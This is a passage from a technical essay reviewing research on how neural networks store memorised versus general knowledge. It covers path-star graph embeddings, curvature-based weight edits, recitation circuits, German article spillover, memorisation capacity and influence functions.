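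The models also succeeded when the path-finding examples trained them to predict only the first node of the path. This is surprising if the models store the edges as a table of pairs. The paths were up to ten steps long, so the models would have to learn a long chain of lookups from the final answer alone. One wrong lookup makes the answer no better than if every lookup were wrong, so the gradient provides almost no guidance until the whole chain works. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with path length. When the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers did no better than chance, even with few paths. They also failed when the edges were in the weights but the researchers froze the embeddings, which prevents the model from forming a map.

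On a map, finding the first node takes a single step, in which the model picks the neighbour of the root closest to the end node. The trained embeddings fit this explanation, since in both kinds of model the last node of a path was closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths.

By contrast, the models that Dai and colleagues tested on biomedical facts recalled nearly every fact but rarely combined two. But the tasks differ in many ways. The path-star models trained from scratch on a single graph and thousands of complete paths, whereas Dai and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on individual facts written as text.

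### Why a map and not a table?

The map also appeared in models trained only on edges, so a model can form it without training on complete paths. When the researchers then trained such a model to find the first node for some of the paths, it did well on the others.

Limited capacity doesn't explain the map either. The embeddings had about 400 dimensions, and by the theorem on associative memories, a layer of that width can store roughly 160,000 pairs. A path-star graph with 50,000 nodes has just under 50,000 edges, or about 100,000 pairs when each edge counts in both directions. In tests on small graphs, the same networks could store all the edges as a table if the embeddings were frozen. Sufficiently wide networks formed maps even without weight decay or dropout, although both helped.

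The map is also no easier to find. In wide networks trained on small graphs, associative storage took two training steps and a map took about a hundred, so the table came first, as in grokking. This makes sense because one gradient step on all the edges adds an outer product for each edge, and these outer products already form the table. A map requires combining information from many edges.

In the grokking experiments, the general solution was eventually more efficient than the table, but on a path-star graph a map saves very little. A table needs an entry for every edge and a map needs a position for every node, and the graph has about as many edges as nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that the table needs at most twice as many bits as the map, and that the sum of its squared weights is also at most twice as large. The usual arguments for shared solutions therefore don't explain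 why the networks move from a table to a map. The researchers call this the memorisation puzzle and leave it unsolved.

They do offer a partial explanation of where the map comes from. It uses the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. For the path A–B–C, this matrix is the sum of two outer products, each from one of its eigenvectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1\\\sqrt2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&\sqrt2&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-\sqrt2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\sqrt2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

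For A and C, the two parts contribute 0.35 and −0.35, which cancel, so a network that stores the matrix exactly gives this pair a score of 0. If the network keeps only the part with the positive sign, the score is 0.35, as in the map. That part describes the path as a whole, while the other alternates from node to node. The map therefore comes from storing the edges incompletely, keeping the large-scale structure and dropping much of the detail.

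Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this preference for large-scale directions in a very simple model, which has one embedding table for both input and output and no layers in between. In tests on small graphs, its embeddings settled into a few large-scale directions, even though they had 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, and training used no weight decay. As the smaller-scale directions faded, the gradient shrank towards zero, so training stopped there. The researchers give a partial proof of this behaviour.

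The simple model can't explain why a network learns a map instead of a table, because it has no matrix that could store an ordinary table. Its maps were also tidier than the transformers'. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage, but they can't separate them in a network with many layers. Deeper networks sometimes also keep the alternating part, which places neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together.

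It is uncertain how far these results extend to language. The tasks were purely symbolic, and the models were small or medium-sized. On the large graphs, path-finding depended on training with the edges in both directions, to avoid the reversal curse, and the models received extra blank tokens to give them more computation before answering. Accuracy was lower on graphs whose paths branch repeatedly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also note that associative storage is enough to explain recall of unconnected facts. The facts about athletes' sports are mostly unconnected, so there is less reason to expect a map for them.

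Still, the experiments weaken the argument that pure memorisation leaves nothing to interpret. The edges are arbitrary, and none helps to predict another, yet the trained embeddings have a recognisable structure that comes from how the facts are connected.

### Storage format and memorisation

Using a lookup table and memorising training data can each occur without the other. A table is a format for storing information, whereas an output is memorised if it is correct for a training item and could not have been inferred from the other training items alone.

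| | Could not be inferred from other training items | Could be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | Arbitrary pairs stored under keys at right angles | Final digits of sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, if each pair has its own entry |
| Shared representation | Edges of a path-star graph | Clock addition with numbers on circles |

Claude doesn't have to memorise the answer to 36 + 59, even if the sum was in its training text, because many other sums have the same final digits and similar sizes. It may still look up the final digit in a table. The path-star models did memorise their graphs' edges, but they stored them in embeddings that also determine the scores of many other pairs of nodes. Changing one node's embedding changes its score with every other node whose embedding isn't at right angles to the change.

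Whether a network has memorised an item and whether it stores items in a table are separate questions, so they need different experiments. To test for memorisation, one can retrain the network without the item and see whether it still gives the right answer. The test for a table is to change a single answer and measure whether the others change too. Even when a fact is memorised, changing it can change other answers, which is why Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric storage to make facts harder to edit or remove one at a time.

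## Whether memorised and general knowledge can be separated in the weights

In the linear model with 100 birds, most of the rule was in one common weight and the penguin's exception was in a private one. Large networks might similarly store general knowledge in weights that many inputs use and memorised items in weights that few inputs use. If so, deleting the rarely used parts should stop a model from reproducing its training text without harming its other abilities.

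Single weights rarely have a role of their own, so the hypothesis is about directions, which are combinations of weights that change together in fixed proportions.

### Sharp for one item, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested the hypothesis by measuring curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a trained network the slope itself is close to zero, so moving the weights a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about

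$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,c\,\epsilon^2$$

In a sharp direction a small movement does a lot of damage, and in a flat one it does little.

Earlier studies measured the curvature for one memorised item at a time and linked such items to sharp directions, since a slight change to the weights can make a network lose an item it has learned exactly. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many inputs, so the earlier finding only appears to contradict the hypothesis.

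A linear model shows why this matters. Suppose 100 examples all have a common feature with value 1, and one of them, which the model has memorised, also has a private feature with value 2. With the loss $\frac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$ on each example, the curvature along each weight is the square of the feature it multiplies.

| Weight | Curvature for the memorised example | For each other example | Average over all 100 |
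|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The loss on the memorised example curves four times as sharply along the private weight as along the common one. Averaged over all 100 examples, the loss curves 1/25 as sharply along the private weight as along the common one, because the other 99 examples don't depend on the private weight.

Computing the curvature for every combination of weights in a large matrix is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. Let $a$ be the input to a weight matrix and $g$ the gradient of the loss at its output. The average curvature along an outer product $uv^\top$ is then roughly

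$$\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]=\lambda\,\mu$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over a sample of text. The factor $\mu$ is large if the direction $v$ is strong in many inputs, and $\lambda$ is large if the loss often depends on the output in direction $u$. The approximation treats the two as independent.

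The averages also supply a set of directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, each at right angles to the others in its set, from which one can rebuild the matrix:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

The edit keeps the pieces with the largest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. For example, if a matrix has two $\lambda$s, 8 and 2, and two $\mu$s, also 8 and 2, its four pieces have curvatures of 64, 16, 16 and 4. The first piece accounts for 64 percent of the total, so keeping 60 percent of the curvature means keeping only that piece.

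These pieces serve a different purpose from those in parameter decomposition, which must matter for particular inputs. The method can sort weights by how widely the model uses them on ordinary text, but it cannot pick out a single fact, because a flat piece may contain traces of thousands of memorised texts.

### Recitation after the edit

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, then kept 60 percent of it in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They used known memorised passages only to choose the layers and settings.

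One test set contained 500 passages from the training text. Given the first 64 tokens of a passage, the unedited model almost always produced the next 48 exactly. The other test set contained 512 historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. The table compares the edit with two alternatives. The SVD edit removes the weakest parts of the matrices without considering curvature, and BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to train a mask that switches off weights. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is on ordinary text.

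| Model | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit suppressed recitation of both kinds of text. BalancedSubnet, which was trained on passages like those in the first set, did much worse on the quotations. It also tended to make the model answer memorised prompts with nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times.

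The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit, which weakens the case that curvature is what matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest parts of a matrix may happen to line up with its sharp directions. It is also possible that many ways of thinning out these layers disrupt recitation. But in a smaller model with a billion parameters, the curvature edit disrupted more quotations, leaving 27.7 percent intact compared with 39.6 percent for the SVD edit.

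Exact recitation is a fragile measure because a single wrong token counts as failure. If errors were equally likely at every token, a model that got 93 percent of tokens right would recite only about 3 percent of the 48-token passages. A score of 16.1 percent on the eight-token quotations would correspond to getting about 80 percent of tokens right. By this rough measure, the edit disrupted the quotations more than the passages, even though a larger share of the quotations survived.

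The experiment with images gives clearer results. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its training photographs. Before the edit, it gave 81.6 percent of these photographs their random label and 10.5 percent their true one. After the edit, it gave 3.5 percent their random label and 66.5 percent their true one. That 66.5 percent was close to its accuracy on new photographs, which the edit raised from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

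### Damage to arithmetic and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues found large differences in how well the language model's other abilities survived the edit, which suggests that the flat directions held more than memorised text.

| Ability | Share of the original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4 → 81.2 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0 → 72.0 |
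| Facts from memory | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7 → 59.8 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5 → 44.7 |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Passages: 99.9 → 3.4 |

Among facts, accuracy fell most for the rarer kinds. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the hypothesis, as does the survival of logical reasoning.

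Arithmetic fits less well, because sums follow a rule. In one problem, the edited model used the same words as the original model to work out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise, specialised weights that are rarely used for other text. Merullo and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

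I think this is a limit of the method rather than of the experiment. Average curvature reflects how often ordinary text uses a direction, not whether the knowledge stored there extends to new cases. The trigonometric circuit for clock addition is fully general, but in a language model only the rare texts that add hours would use it, so its average curvature would be low. Conversely, a phrase that occurs in many texts can be both memorised and widely used. For instance, the edited model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution, though it could no longer produce the line after "Double, double toil and trouble".

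A general ability could also consist of several narrow parts. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier argument that ordinary training often leaves related concepts disconnected inside a network, even when its outputs are right.

The link between flat directions and narrow use is still useful for editing models. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that they do little damage to a model's existing abilities. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit erases memories completely, and they expect that some would resurface after further training.

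### Wrong sums built on right ones

Deleting part of a network can show that reciting memorised items depends on that part, but not whether it also depends on general mechanisms elsewhere in the network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for this second kind of dependence in small transformers they trained from scratch.

In the first of two tasks, the network learned 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. For 5 percent of them, the researchers replaced the sum with a number in which every digit was wrong, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108. In the second, it learned facts about invented people and the answers to questions that combine two of those facts, such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. Some of these answers were also wrong. By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers they had been taught and still answered nearly all new questions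 correctly.

The networks learned the rule first. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the correct answer to almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never been given those answers. Only after step 5,000 did it begin to replace them with the wrong ones. (Like the rest of the analysis, these figures concern the first digit of the answer.)

The network often still calculated the right answers after it had memorised the wrong ones. Du and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to its activations just before the last layer, which gave a score for each digit. The correct digit scored highest for about half of the mislabelled sums, and the memorised digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, the memorised digit scored highest almost every time.

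The researchers then looked for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that can reproduce most of a behaviour. They found one for answering new questions and one for giving memorised wrong answers. The two overlapped substantially, and the first was often a subset of the second. For addition, the overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the memorisation circuit contained a very large share of the network's connections, and a circuit that large would contain much of almost any other.

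Three interventions give stronger evidence:

- In the task about people, Du and colleagues erased the name of the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor, from the network's internal numbers. A memorised answer does not require this name, since the network could go straight from the question to the answer. Erasing it still made the memorised answers much less probable, though it did more harm to the correct answers to new questions.
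- They disabled attention heads that carry particular parts of the question. In the task about people, this damaged general answers more than memorised ones. In addition, the memorised answers also depended on heads that hardly mattered for the rule. A table that needs an exact match should have failed completely when any part of its key was missing.
- They replaced the activity of feed-forward neurons in the finished addition network with the activity of the same neurons from before it memorised the errors. This removed most of the memorised answers and restored perfect accuracy on new sums.

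The second intervention rules out an exact-match table but not an associative memory, in which a key can consist of several overlapping parts and losing one of them only weakens the output.

The third shows what memorising had changed. One neuron, for example, was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7,564, its activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Its general pattern stayed much the same, so the network had stored the exception as a small local drop in a general response.

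Du and colleagues' results are compatible with separable knowledge because the general mechanism works just as well without the changes that store the errors, even though the memorised answers depend on that mechanism. Removing those changes therefore lets the network give the right answer, and something similar seems to have happened with the mislabelled photographs after the curvature edit. Editing the general mechanism would damage the memorised answers too.

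These networks are small. The largest reported had half a billion parameters and was trained from scratch on the addition task alone. It too calculated the right answers in early layers and replaced them in later ones. The errors were also few, and with many more, the rule would eventually break down.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

Du and colleagues studied wrong answers, and reciting a whole passage might work differently. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits behind such recitation in GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model. From about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts, they selected 4,047 for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

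The researchers shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting, to find the token where recitation began. They could then compare the point where the model would either start reciting or write something else with the point where it had already received the first token of the memorised continuation and only had to carry on. To test a set of connections, they replaced the signals passing through them with signals from a contrasting text.

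A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the total, could account for starting a recitation of memorised text, and a circuit of 14 could account for continuing it. Interfering with the larger circuit also stopped recitations already under way, and accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97 to about 13 percent. The smaller circuit had much less effect on whether a recitation started.

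Both circuits prevented recitation across different kinds of text. On code, for instance, the larger one reduced accuracy on the memorised token from 77.6 to 9.3 percent. Inducing recitation was much harder. The 14-connection circuit raised accuracy on code only from about 10 to 13 percent. Lasy and colleagues suggest that preventing recitation may only require promoting other tokens, while inducing it requires the right context.

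Each connection joins whole components that have many thousands of weights each, so a circuit with 14 connections doesn't mean that 14 weights hold the memories. The circuit describes the route signals take rather than where text is stored. The circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from carefully matched texts. The researchers were sceptical of the smaller circuit and think it may be only part of the mechanism.

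Many of the examples are formulaic, too. In a typical one, the memorised text is a one-line biography of a Polish weightlifter followed by "He". A model that had never seen this biography could predict "He" from thousands of similar ones. The circuit may therefore partly serve a general template.

### German articles and the words they share

Researchers can also test the hypothesis with grammar, by changing the weights for one instance of a rule and checking whether the other instances change as the rule predicts. The German word for "the" depends on the noun's gender and case (its role in the sentence), and several combinations of gender and case have the same form.

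| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied six language models with between 109 million and 3.2 billion parameters. For each swap of one grammatical article for another, they compared the gradients for the right and wrong articles in many sentences, and learned one direction of weight changes that makes the swap more likely. They then moved the weights slightly in that direction and measured the effect on every combination of gender and case.

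One direction changed "der" to "die" for feminine genitive nouns, as if they were accusative. If a model represented gender and case separately, this change might extend to masculine genitives, but it should not affect masculine nominatives, which take "der" for a different grammatical reason. In GermanBERT, the probability of "die" rose by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitives, 1.40 for feminine datives and 0.66 for masculine nominatives, but by only 0.18 in text without articles.

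Across the models, some changes followed the grammar and others followed the word "der". Drechsel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. For each pair of articles, they compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each version of the swap. The two most similar versions shared 75 to 90 percent of these weights, averaged over the models, compared with 38.9 percent in a control group of swaps between different articles.

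They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of abstract rules. I am not convinced that this kind of spillover shows memorisation. Suppose a model first works out gender and case by a perfect rule and then chooses the word. The masculine nominative and feminine genitive both lead to the same row of the output table, so a step that weakens "der" and strengthens "die" near the output will affect both. The tangent kernel predicts spillover between them, however abstract the earlier processing is. A lookup table with a separate entry for each sentence would show no spillover.

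The result is evidence against the idea that one can change the rule for a single gender and case without affecting the others. The result may also depend on model size, since the largest model, a version of Llama, did not show the clearest violation of the grammar that the others did. But this comparison is uncertain because the researchers had to add a component to models that normally process text only from left to right. The researchers deliberately kept the effects small, mostly below one percentage point, to avoid damaging the models in general.

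### How many bits a weight can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network memorises in total, which none of these experiments shows. It did this by using models to compress text, without looking inside the weights. A token that a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, as in the comparison of sizes for Llama 3.

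A trained model can shorten a text because it knows the language or because it has stored that particular text. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a reference model that represents general knowledge. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference model:

$$\text{mem}(x)\approx-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\log_2\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

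If the reference model gives a word a probability of 1/8 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the saving is $3-1=2$ bits. If the reference model predicts the word at least as well as the trained model, the saving is zero.

The researchers first trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Nothing about one sequence helps to predict another, so anything a model learns about them is memorised. With more sequences, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. This capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, and was nearly proportional to the number of parameters across different widths and depths. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

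This makes a complete lookup table of the training text even less plausible. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can hold about 29 billion bits. Even at one bit per token, its training text would need about 520 times that much space, up from the 120 times calculated earlier using 16 bits per weight.

On real text, unintended memorisation grew with the size of the training set until it reached the model's capacity. With still more text, memorisation fell and the models improved on new text. Morris and colleagues describe this as the beginning of grokking, though it came from adding data, not from training longer on the same examples. Around the same point, the loss on new text rose and then fell as the data grew, as it did in the toy models that switched from storing examples to storing features.

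A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise in total, but does little to determine whether it memorises a particular text. A 50-token passage that takes 5 bits per token to store, beyond what general knowledge supplies, occupies only 250 bits, so a model with a capacity of 29 billion bits has room for a great many such passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models recite more of their training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of the passage. A very large training set can therefore lower memorisation of the average text while repeated passages remain easy to extract.

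### Tracing answers to documents

Influence functions approach the question from the training data. They estimate how an answer would change if a given document had more weight in training, without training the model again. For a document $x$ and a measure $f$ of the answer, such as its log probability, the estimate is

$$I_f(x)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

where $H$ holds the average curvature of the loss. Like the tangent kernel, this combines the gradients for two inputs, but it also divides the contribution of each direction by its curvature. In the linear example, the private weight has a curvature of 0.04, so its contribution is multiplied by 25. A document can therefore have a strong influence on an answer if the two share a direction that little other text uses.

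*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made influence functions feasible to calculate for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential documents were more abstractly related to the answer. But influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order, in line with the reversal curse.

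Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how training documents influence factual answers and reasoning. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions required doing two-step arithmetic, calculating slopes or solving linear equations.

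In three of four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one, but almost never for the mathematical questions. Many of the influential documents for questions about slopes contained a formula or code for calculating them.

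This agrees with the hypothesis, but it isn't fully independent evidence from the curvature edit, because both methods use versions of K-FAC. The accuracy of the estimates is also disputed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. However, when Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. That supports the rankings for fine-tuning, but repeating the test for the pre-training of such a model would be too expensive.

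### Different meanings and real conflicts

The researchers do not all mean the same thing by memorisation, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement.

| Work | What counts as memorised |
|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues; Lasy and colleagues; Merullo and colleagues (language) | A training text that the model continues word for word |
| Du and colleagues; Merullo and colleagues (images) | A wrong answer that the model learned from its training data |
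| Morris and colleagues | Information about a text beyond what a reference model can predict |
| Drechsel and colleagues | A choice that depends on associations between words instead of a grammatical rule |

The weightlifter's biography is memorised in the first sense but may contain almost no memorised information in the third. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model asked for $2^{100}$ might give the 31-digit answer because it saw the number in training or because it can multiply. A wrong sum is memorised in the second and third senses. The spillover between German articles involves no particular training text, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a model can lose memorised passages while keeping its general abilities.

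Two studies of the same model disagree about how easily recitation can be disrupted. Lasy and colleagues found it easy to stop and hard to induce. They note that Stoehr and colleagues (2024) had found memorised passages harder to disrupt than others by changing the weights with the largest gradients. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger starts a recitation, while the text is stored throughout the network. Recitation would then be easy to stop by blocking the trigger, even though the text would be hard to erase. This would also explain why memories might return after an edit, but neither study tested the idea directly.

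Findings on arithmetic also conflict. Ruis and colleagues found that it relies on widely shared documents, while Merullo and colleagues found that it depends on narrowly used weights. This is probably because they measured different parts of an answer. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence on the whole written solution, most of which explains the steps. In the sheep problem, the edited model kept those steps and got only the final sum wrong. A model could have learned the procedure from many documents and still use specialised weights to look up or calculate each digit, as the features for final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest. Measuring influence separately for a solution's words and its calculated digits would test this.
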